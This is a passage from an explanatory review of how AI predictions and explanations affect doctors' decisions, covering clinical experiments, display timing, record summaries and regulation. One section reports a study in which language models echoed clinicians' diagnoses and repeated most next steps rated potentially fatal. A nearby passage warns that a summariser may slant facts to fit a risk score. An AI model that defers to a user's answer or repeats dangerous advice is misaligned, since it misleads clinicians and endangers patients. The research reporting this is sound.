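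The measure of deference is also doubtful for physicians. A physician who ignored the AI and had an accuracy of 11.5% would, about three-quarters of the time, get every photograph wrong that the AI got wrong, and could then be counted as deferential. This also weakens the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own, because people who are bad at the task are more likely to get those few photographs wrong whether or not they defer to the AI.

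These experiments don't show that asking doctors to judge first prevents deference, but it is still a reasonable precaution because it didn't reduce final accuracy.

### Combining text with a heatmap

Kayser and colleagues compared text explanations with heatmaps among 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose X-rays so that the classifier was right 70% of the time, and three experienced radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

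Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. However, when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. A wrong suggestion with a relatively correct text explanation misled participants most, making them about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

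When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because poor text was less likely than a poor heatmap to make them reject the AI's answer. As with the laypeople judging moles, text encouraged participants to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Text and heatmaps together worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation. A heatmap over the wrong part of the lung may have led them to doubt a plausible sentence. But a hospital can't arrange this, because it would have to know in advance which suggestions were wrong.

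Participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked the model with text highest and the one with heatmaps lowest. They estimated that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate. They also spent longer on each X-ray when shown both text and heatmaps (43 seconds) than when shown no explanation (36 seconds).

Designers can also arrange written reasons as a diagram or table. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts with 22 general practitioners in China, who diagnosed lung diseases with an AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Decision trees took the least mental effort, flowcharts took the longest, and participants trusted highlighted text most. The layout did not significantly affect accuracy, but the task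 was too easy to reveal much of a difference, because participants chose from three options and were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable version of the AI.

### Why the two large experiments differ

The radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, while the primary-care physicians did slightly worse with written explanations. The experiments differed in several ways that could account for this:

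| | Radiologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Specialists in reading scans | Not specialists in skin disease |
| Case material | Written description and scan | Photograph only |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 itself | A separate classifier |
| Request to the language model | Explain step by step | Give short bullet points |
| Same diagnoses in every format | No | Yes |
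| Effect of fuller text on accuracy | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

The radiologists could compare the reasoning with a written description and their own knowledge of scans, whereas the physicians had only a photograph, usually of a condition they could not recognise. A bullet point about a scaly patch is easy to confirm, but it doesn't help a physician who doesn't know which diseases cause such patches. The prompts may matter too, because a model asked only for features that support a diagnosis leaves out anything that counts against it.

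These explanations are plausible, but the simplest explanation is that the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning also received slightly better diagnoses. The two results differ by about 15 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14, so chance could also account for much of the gap. The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so a small benefit in that range would fit both experiments.

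Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, although the radiologists took part in late 2025. Current models are considerably more accurate, so doctors who follow them will be misled less often, but their explanations may not make the remaining errors easier to notice. In the T-FIX benchmark, models that gave more expert-sounding reasons were not consistently more accurate. Future trials will need more cases, since a model that is right 95% of the time makes only one error in 20 cases on average.

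### Summaries of patient records

Language models also summarise patient records, which can run to hundreds of pages. A summary does not have to explain a prediction, but it affects which facts a doctor sees before forming a hypothesis. Consider two summaries of the intensive-care patient's night, with some invented details:

- "Two days after abdominal surgery. Lactate has risen to 3.1, with fast breathing and low blood pressure, concerning for sepsis."
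- "Two days after abdominal surgery. Blood pressure fell to 98 after an increase in epidural pain relief at 1 a.m. Lactate is 3.1."

The measurements in both summaries could all be correct, but the first summary points the doctor towards infection and the second towards a side effect of the epidural, which can lower blood pressure. The phrase "concerning for sepsis" is an interpretation, though it appears in the same sentence as the measurements. A safer summary would report the measurements and the epidural first, and label any interpretation as one.

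The order of information in a summary could matter even when nothing is missing. The radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually repeated the first one when it was wrong, even in some cases where the second was correct. The experiment didn't test summaries of records, but a doctor reading a long one at 4 a.m. could easily give too much weight to the first few lines.

Doctors can catch a false statement in a summary by checking it against the record, as one physician did with the AICare tool. Links from each statement to the original note make this quicker, but they help only if someone follows them. If one of 20 statements is false and a doctor checks five at random, the doctor has a 25% chance of finding it.

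Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link. If a summary leaves out the epidural, a doctor could verify every line and still not learn about it. For facts that are nearly always important, such as allergies, recent procedures and changes in medication, the display could have fixed headings that show "none found" when the model finds nothing, which at least prompts the doctor to look. The summary should also give the time of the latest note it covers, so that the doctor knows where to start reading.

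A summary can also appear to confirm a prediction that influenced it. If the language model receives the 34% risk score before it summarises the record, it may select facts that fit a high score. The doctor could then mistake the score and the summary for two independent pieces of evidence. Developers can avoid this by withholding the score from the language model.

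## When to show the output and its explanation

A language model that has not seen the 34% score cannot slant its summary to fit it. A hospital can protect its doctors in a similar way, by keeping the score off the screen until they have formed a view of their own. It can offer the same prediction and explanation in at least five ways:

| What the doctor gets | What the design should prevent |
|---|---|
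| Score and explanation together with the record | Missed warnings and lost time |
| Score only after recording a first judgement | Anchoring on the model |
| Explanation only on request | Information overload |
| Explanation only when doctor and model disagree | Accepting or dismissing the advice without thought |
| A suggested next step instead of a verdict | Reducing the decision to yes or no |

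### Before or after a first judgement

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the first two options in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

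| | AI shown at once | AI shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy is not very informative here because only 7% of the findings were present. The clearest sign of anchoring is in findings near the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same for both. Those who judged first marked 25% and 40%. Anchoring was minimal for findings that needed immediate care.

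Judging first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements with the AI. They seem to have anchored on their own first answers instead of on the AI's. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

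A larger trial with doctors found little difference in overall scores. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes how 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its diagnoses before giving their own, and others saw them afterwards. The system then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

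Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they judged the case themselves first. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI. The three-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case. That difference was not significant, but it rose to a significant 92 seconds when six participants who had not followed the instructions were excluded. For a doctor with 20 patients, an extra 57 seconds each would add 19 minutes.

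These results fit the dermatology experiments, in which the order did not significantly change final accuracy. Asking for a first judgement is therefore weak protection against bad advice, but it does leave a record of the doctor's unaided judgement, which a hospital needs to detect a loss of skill.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

Letting the doctor go first creates another problem. If the AI can read the doctor's answer, it may repeat it, and the doctor could easily mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues designed their AI to assess each case independently. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first.

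Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's list of diagnoses affects a model's output, in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

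The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Telling models that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy in the three models tested this way. A more direct safeguard is to run the model on the case alone, save its answer, and only then let it compare that answer with the clinician's.

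### Using a diagnostic agent during or after reasoning

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared two times for showing physicians the output of PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before it gives a diagnosis. The 82 cases were difficult hormonal disorders, many of them very rare. In serial use, physicians made a diagnosis and then reviewed it with PULSE's output. In concurrent use, they had the output alongside the case from the start.

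| Who made the diagnosis | Use of PULSE | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One senior specialist | None | 65.9% |
| Junior specialists, average | None | 34.6% |
| Residents, average | None | 23.4% |
| Five junior specialists | Serial | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| Three junior specialists | Concurrent | 45.1% to 59.8% |
| Three residents | Concurrent | 48.8% to 62.2% |
| PULSE alone | – | 57.3% |

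Residents who used PULSE concurrently did about as well as junior specialists who used it. The study can't show whether the concurrent order was responsible, because no residents used PULSE serially. It also can't show whether senior specialists benefit, because the only one who took part worked without PULSE. Huang and colleagues do not report how much time each order took.

Surprisingly, physicians who judged first ended up closer to the AI, PULSE, than those who used it concurrently. Either the physician or PULSE, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases when physicians judged first, compared with 12% to 37% in concurrent use. The researchers interpret the wider gap as independent judgement. But this independence did not always help, since concurrent users were right where PULSE was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases and wrong where it was right in 7% to 24%.

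The veterinary radiologists showed the opposite pattern, with less agreement when they judged first. Differences in task difficulty may explain this. A radiologist reading an ordinary X-ray has reason to keep the first answer, while a junior specialist facing a disease that affects fewer than one person in 100,000 may be willing to give it up. Each PULSE group had three to five physicians, so individual habits could also explain the difference.

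### Designs that force people to think

A first judgement is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person reason about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. Its 199 participants were online workers, not experts. From photographs of meals, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of their carbohydrate content and flavour.

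Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers tried three forcing designs with the others: a button that revealed both, a first answer that participants could update, and a 30-second wait.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

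When the AI was wrong, participants with the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its advice immediately. Participants with the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, accuracy on those meals was 67% with forcing and 72% without. The designs seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

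Participants who liked a design more, or trusted the AI more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, the forcing designs were rated significantly worse only for complexity (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the full task of choosing both ingredients.

### Explanations on request or after a disagreement

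Hiding an explanation behind a button saves space, and it saves reading time for doctors who don't need the explanation. The meal experiment did not test this choice on its own, because its button also hid the suggestion. The main danger is that nobody presses the button. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed six US clinicians whose hospital had a commercial sepsis model in its record system. The software could show how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew this.

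A system could instead show the explanation when the doctor and the model disagree. Sheng and colleagues found several interfaces that let clinicians call up explanations in such cases. When the two agree, the prediction alone may be enough to confirm the doctor's decision, and the doctor doesn't have to spend time reading an explanation.

The nearest experiment tested reminders of responsibility rather than explanations. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. One group received reminders about responsibility specifically when they disagreed with the AI. Their final diagnoses were right 72% of the time, significantly more often than the control group's 59%.

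Two other groups were told that they were fully responsible or that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. They scored 60% and 50%, respectively, neither significantly different from the control group. The messages differed between groups as well as the timing, so we can't tell whether the timing produced the gain. Each group also had only 24 physicians. Still, the gain is a reason to test whether an explanation shown at the same moment would help.

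Using disagreement as the trigger misses cases in which the doctor and the model make the same mistake. Such cases may be common, since doctors in the simulated primary-care consultations often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software without seeing its suggestion.

### SepsisLab and the next laboratory test

Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians, who ignored their hospital's sepsis score partly because it did not indicate what to do next. The researchers therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that helps doctors gather evidence before they reach a diagnosis. It plots the patient's past risk as a solid line and the forecast for the next four hours as a dashed one, with a shaded band for uncertainty. Beside the plot, it lists the five missing lab tests that would reduce the uncertainty most.

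To rank the tests, SepsisLab does the following:

1. It fills in all the missing results with plausible values, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the predictions is the current uncertainty, U.
2. For one missing test, it draws 500 possible results. It holds each of them fixed in turn and repeats the first step with the other tests still unknown. The average standard deviation is Uᵢ.
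3. It ranks the tests by U − Uᵢ, the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Suppose the intensive-care patient's lactate and white-cell count are both missing, and U is 12 percentage points. If knowing the lactate would reduce U to 5 points on average, and knowing the white-cell count would reduce it to 10, lactate ranks first. Before ordering the test, the doctor can click on lactate to see how much the shaded band would probably narrow.

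Zhang and colleagues tested the method on stored patient records. Without any laboratory results, the model had an AUC of 0.79. Restoring the 9.6% of results that the method selected raised the AUC to 0.89, close to the 0.90 that the model reached with all of them.

The test that most reduces the model's uncertainty may not be the most useful one for the patient. If the forecast ranges from 60% to 90% and the doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 30%, a lactate result could narrow that range without changing the treatment. A test that distinguished sepsis from internal bleeding might be far more useful, even if it hardly affected the sepsis score. Waiting for a result can also delay treatment.

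In a heuristic evaluation of SepsisLab, the same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten stored patient cases and commented on it, in sessions of about half an hour. All six liked the forecast and the suggested tests, though one physician warned against showing too much at once. Their approval is unsurprising, since they had criticised the old system in the interviews that shaped the new one. The evaluation did not measure whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately.

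SepsisLab leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, but its risk curve can still anchor the doctor's judgment. Two-factor retrieval also requires clinicians to compare the image with past cases rather than just accept a label.

### Late alerts and urgent patients

Interviews about the older sepsis model show the problems that late alerts can cause. An emergency physician said that following the model's alerts would put staff three to four hours behind their own diagnoses. Alerts sometimes arrived after treatment had begun, and nurses still had to respond to them. Nurses could silence an alert temporarily, but it would fire again.

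The same physician estimated that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so they stop paying attention to inaccurate alerts. Requiring them to read an explanation or make their own judgement first at every alert would probably worsen this alert fatigue.

Asking doctors to judge a case before they see the model's output also works poorly with alerts. An alert reveals that the model has classified the patient as high-risk, so any judgement the doctor records afterwards is no longer independent. Three of the 12 health professionals whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed said that clinicians should see high-risk predictions immediately in emergencies such as sepsis. A radiologist reading routine scans can more easily take a minute to judge first.

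Sheng and colleagues describe 12 recurring design patterns, six for combining information on the screen and six for interaction. Their interviews and review suggest when some of these are suitable:

| Pattern | When it helps | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Past and forecast risk on one chart | Judging a trend | Needs data over time |
| Contributions beside or over the patient's data | Finding important values among many | An overlay can obscure the data |
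| Patient compared with similar patients | Judging whether an unfamiliar score is high | A poorly chosen group misleads |
| Prediction delayed until a first judgement | Less experienced staff | Unsuitable for urgent cases |
| Explanation hidden by default | Limited time, complex explanation | Heatmaps may be simple enough to show at once |
| Facts about the model on request | Routine use | The source of the training data may need to stay visible |
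| Changing a value to see the new prediction | Comparing treatments | Values such as blood pressure and heart rate change together |

These are reasonable starting points, but they rest on designers' arguments and clinicians' opinions, not on measured accuracy.

### Different displays for seniors and juniors

Nine of the 12 professionals thought that delaying the prediction might be more useful for novices, who could otherwise accept it too readily. The PULSE results suggest otherwise, because residents did well when they saw the output from the start. Both could be true, because a resident who sees the output early may make a better diagnosis at the time but get less practice at forming hypotheses. None of these studies measured what residents could do later without help.

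A teaching hospital could therefore delay the output during supervised training cases and show it immediately on a night shift. The case for a separate display for senior clinicians is weaker still. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience did not significantly affect scores, and the PULSE study has no results for a senior specialist using AI.

Rank is also a crude guide to what someone needs, since a senior kidney specialist may be a novice at reading skin photographs. If users can open more detail when a case is unfamiliar, designers don't have to guess how much each user needs. The main screen also stays the same for everyone, so a resident who phones a senior colleague at 4 a.m. can discuss a display they both know.

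## Testing explanations with the experts who will use them

Designers' arguments and clinicians' preferences can narrow the choice of display, but testing whether an explanation improves decisions requires an experiment. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) set four requirements for such an experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The experiment should use the real task, scored against the organisation's goals, with real data and the people who do the job. It should also isolate the effect of the explanation and include enough cases to detect it.

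### What to compare

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs at least three conditions: no aid, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists used recorded data from operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen). The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions, explained by Shapley values, than without any aid. But nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. A fourth condition, with a meaningless explanation, shows whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence.

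A test should use the model's own mistakes, shown with the explanations it produced for them, rather than errors that researchers add by hand, as in the Milan mammogram experiment. A good model makes few mistakes, so researchers may have to include more of them than experts would see at work. They can then report results separately for right and wrong advice and weight those results by the model's real error rate. The weighting is imperfect because experts who see many errors may become more suspicious than usual.

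### Only correct advice, or only ten readers

Suppose an explanation only makes the model's advice more persuasive. Experts working alone answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. When they disagree with the model, they switch to its answer 60% of the time if they see only the prediction, and 80% of the time if they also see the explanation. Neither rate depends on whether the model is right.

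| Correct answers | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 88% | 94% |
| Model wrong | 28% | 14% |
| All cases, if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 78% |
| All cases, if the model is right 60% of the time | 64% | 62% |

An experiment that gave experts only correct advice would find a gain of six points. It would also find a gain for any other explanation that persuades people, including a false one. But this explanation helps only if the model is right more often than the experts, who are right 70% of the time, because each expert it persuades to switch gives the model's answer instead of their own.

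An experiment with few experts can miss a real improvement. Suppose ten experts each judge 65 cases with only the prediction and another 65 with both the prediction and the explanation, and are right about 70% of the time. By chance alone, the change in each expert's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The standard error of the average change would then be 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, so the average gain would have to exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant.

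If the explanation really adds four points, this experiment has about a 30% chance of a significant result, and a significant result will usually show a gain larger than the true one. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 34 experts. The sonographer study was about the size of this example, so its failure to find a significant benefit from explanations is weak evidence that there is none.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

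Two experiments at the same online merchant show how much the design can matter. The merchant's model scores each order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system approves most orders below 500 and declines most above 617, and human analysts review those in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had three professional analysts judge past orders. The analysts saw the order data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with a list of feature contributions. The lists came from three methods: TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees; TreeInterpreter, also made for such models; and LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original around one case. Both the scores and the explanations affected the analysts' accuracy, and the researchers credited the explanations with a significant improvement.

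Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first experiment, brought back the same three analysts with new orders and made the test more like the job:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 50%, by selection | 15%, the actual rate among reviewed orders |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Share of possible revenue lost |
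| Meaningless explanations | None | Random features, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of the order |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions to analysts | Only after explanations | In every condition |

The new measure accounts for the cost of each mistake. A legitimate $100 order is worth $400 to the merchant, including $300 in expected future purchases by the customer. Wrongly declining it costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because it can also attract more fraud and bring penalties from card processors. The researchers based these values on data and discussions with the analysts, and report that changing them did not alter the findings.

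Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences. If three of 20 $100 orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 17 times and loses $900 of a possible $6,800, or 13.2%. An analyst who catches all three frauds but declines three legitimate orders is also right 17 times but loses only $240, or 3.5%.

The results of the second experiment were as follows:

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per order |
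|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

The score made analysts significantly faster and more accurate, but did not noticeably reduce the revenue lost. They declined fewer legitimate orders, but those mistakes lose little money, and they caught no more fraud. They also passed fewer orders to senior analysts (2.2%, down from 5.9%). The researchers counted each of these as ten minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Practice may have helped too, since the analysts worked without the score first.

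Adding explanations did not significantly change revenue lost, accuracy or the share of orders passed on. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

The new measure alone cannot explain why the benefit of explanations disappeared, because accuracy did not improve this time either. The share of orders that were fraudulent is a more likely reason. For example, an explanation might make analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 10 percentage points more of the fraud but wrongly decline 5 points more of the legitimate orders. Accuracy would then rise by 2.5 points if half of the orders were fraudulent, but fall by 2.75 points if 15% were. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment cannot show which change mattered.

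It also does not prove that the explanations had no effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so even the apparent drop in fraud caught, from 49% to about 39%, could be due to chance. The analysts also didn't receive the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work. In interviews afterwards, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features had lined up with past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanation to direct them to the relevant data.

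### What researchers usually measure

Few published evaluations come close to this design. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail and kept 82. They rejected 84 because these had no evaluation with users, 39 because nobody had evaluated the explanation itself, and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. They observe that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance, but researchers define these differently and disagree about which matter most.

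Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Some used more than one method:

| How researchers measured trust | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Participants' own ratings | 41 |
| Interviews and similar methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as overriding the AI | 17 |
| Whether trust matched the AI's correctness | 6 |

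Only the last method comes close to measuring appropriate reliance. Strong and colleagues warn that a rise in reported trust is not evidence of appropriate reliance. About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but this figure combines results for accuracy, speed and user acceptance, and few studies tracked what happened to patients.

The fraud analysts' results show why ratings can't replace a measure of accuracy. With real explanations, the share of decisions they said they were sure about rose by more than ten percentage points, but the decisions were no better. With random or irrelevant features, they rated the information on the screen as worse than the order data alone, even though they still had all of that data plus the score. Their decisions were about as good as before.

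People usually rate an explanation before they know whether the prediction was right, so they can judge only how sensible the explanation looks. Ratings still help to find out whether staff can read a display and would be willing to use it.

### When an expert and a model beat either alone

A more demanding test is whether the expert using the model is more accurate than either the expert or the model alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when this happens for yes-or-no decisions. They code each case with three digits that record whether the expert's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a case coded 101, the expert was right, the model was wrong and the expert kept the first answer.

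If experts never depart from an answer that they and the model share, the pair beats both members when

P(101) > P(010) and P(011) > P(100)

where P is the share of cases with that code. The first condition means that experts who override the model are right to do so more often than not. The second means the same for experts who give in to it. In practice, people sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the model agreed, so the general conditions are

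P(101) + P(001) > P(010) + P(110)

P(011) + P(001) > P(100) + P(110)

The first line compares the number of the model's mistakes that the pair corrected with the number of its correct answers that the pair replaced with wrong ones. The second does the same for the expert's answers. In the invented example with 100 cases, the pair corrected seven of the model's mistakes and replaced six of its correct answers with wrong ones, so it got one more case right than the model did.

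These conditions are a form of bookkeeping. They follow from the definition of beating both members, and do not tell a designer how to achieve it. But they do show where a pair is losing cases, as in the seven sets of clinical data to which Campagner and colleagues applied them. In all seven, clinicians judged first and then saw the AI's answer:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overrode AI (101) | Wrongly overrode AI (010) |
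|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians performed better with the AI than without it in every task, but they outperformed the AI alone in only three: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and bowel lesions. The gain for spinal X-rays is the least certain because the data contain 288 judgements, whereas seven orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would make 84.

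In the four tasks where the pair fell short, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts from the knee study suggest that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by relying on the AI too little. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer in 238 of 284 cases (84%), while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave up theirs in only 21 of 223 (9%). Judging first may have encouraged this under-reliance.

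An expert and a model together can also outperform either one alone even when the expert doesn't rely on the model appropriately. In the colitis study, clinicians who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The clinicians and the AI together still outperformed either alone because the clinicians caught many of the AI's mistakes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an explanation. To isolate it, researchers would have to count the same patterns with and without an explanation. A good explanation should reduce mistaken overrides without reducing correct ones.

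### Readers who respond differently

An average can hide opposite effects. If five experts gain ten points from an explanation and five lose six, the average is a gain of two points. Among the ten sonographers, explanations reduced the error of six and increased that of four. Radiologists also respond differently to the same aid. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

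Experts' attitudes to AI matter as well as their experience. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations in ten of 11 studies. An explanation tested only on enthusiastic volunteers may therefore affect their sceptical colleagues differently. Only five of the reviewed studies measured performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is hard to tell why an aid helped some clinicians and not others.

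Real differences between experts are hard to separate from chance. With 65 cases in each condition, an expert's accuracy can easily change by eight points by chance, so one such test is not enough to show that explanations harm a particular radiologist. With ten times as many cases, the standard deviation due to chance falls to about 2.5 points. Few experiments can include that many cases per expert, but a hospital that records first and final judgements in routine work could collect them over time, provided it later learns the correct diagnoses.

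### What regulators require clinicians to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software twice in January 2026. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, a 2016 law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. To meet this criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends telling them:

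- who should use the software, and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- in plain language, how the method works, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical studies
- for the individual patient, the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value

To avoid overloading users, the guidance also advises putting the information that matters most for the decision first, with more detail available. Developers can meet the criterion in ways other than these recommendations.

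Neither of the models used for the patient at 34% would qualify for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, and the FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Both models would remain devices under FDA oversight, and this guidance does not set the requirements for such devices. Strong and colleagues note that a separate set of FDA principles for machine-learning devices does emphasise how the human and the AI perform together.

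In the European Union, the AI Act sets rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people overseeing such a system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available tools for doing so
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system

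As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 explicitly calls for evidence that an explanation improves decisions. The FDA asks for a description of the studies that validated the algorithm, and says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to see whether they meet the fourth criterion. Such testing can show that clinicians find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but clinicians who do both could still follow bad advice. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which might support a demand for evidence, but it does not say how to test effectiveness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but people who know about a bias do not necessarily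 avoid it.

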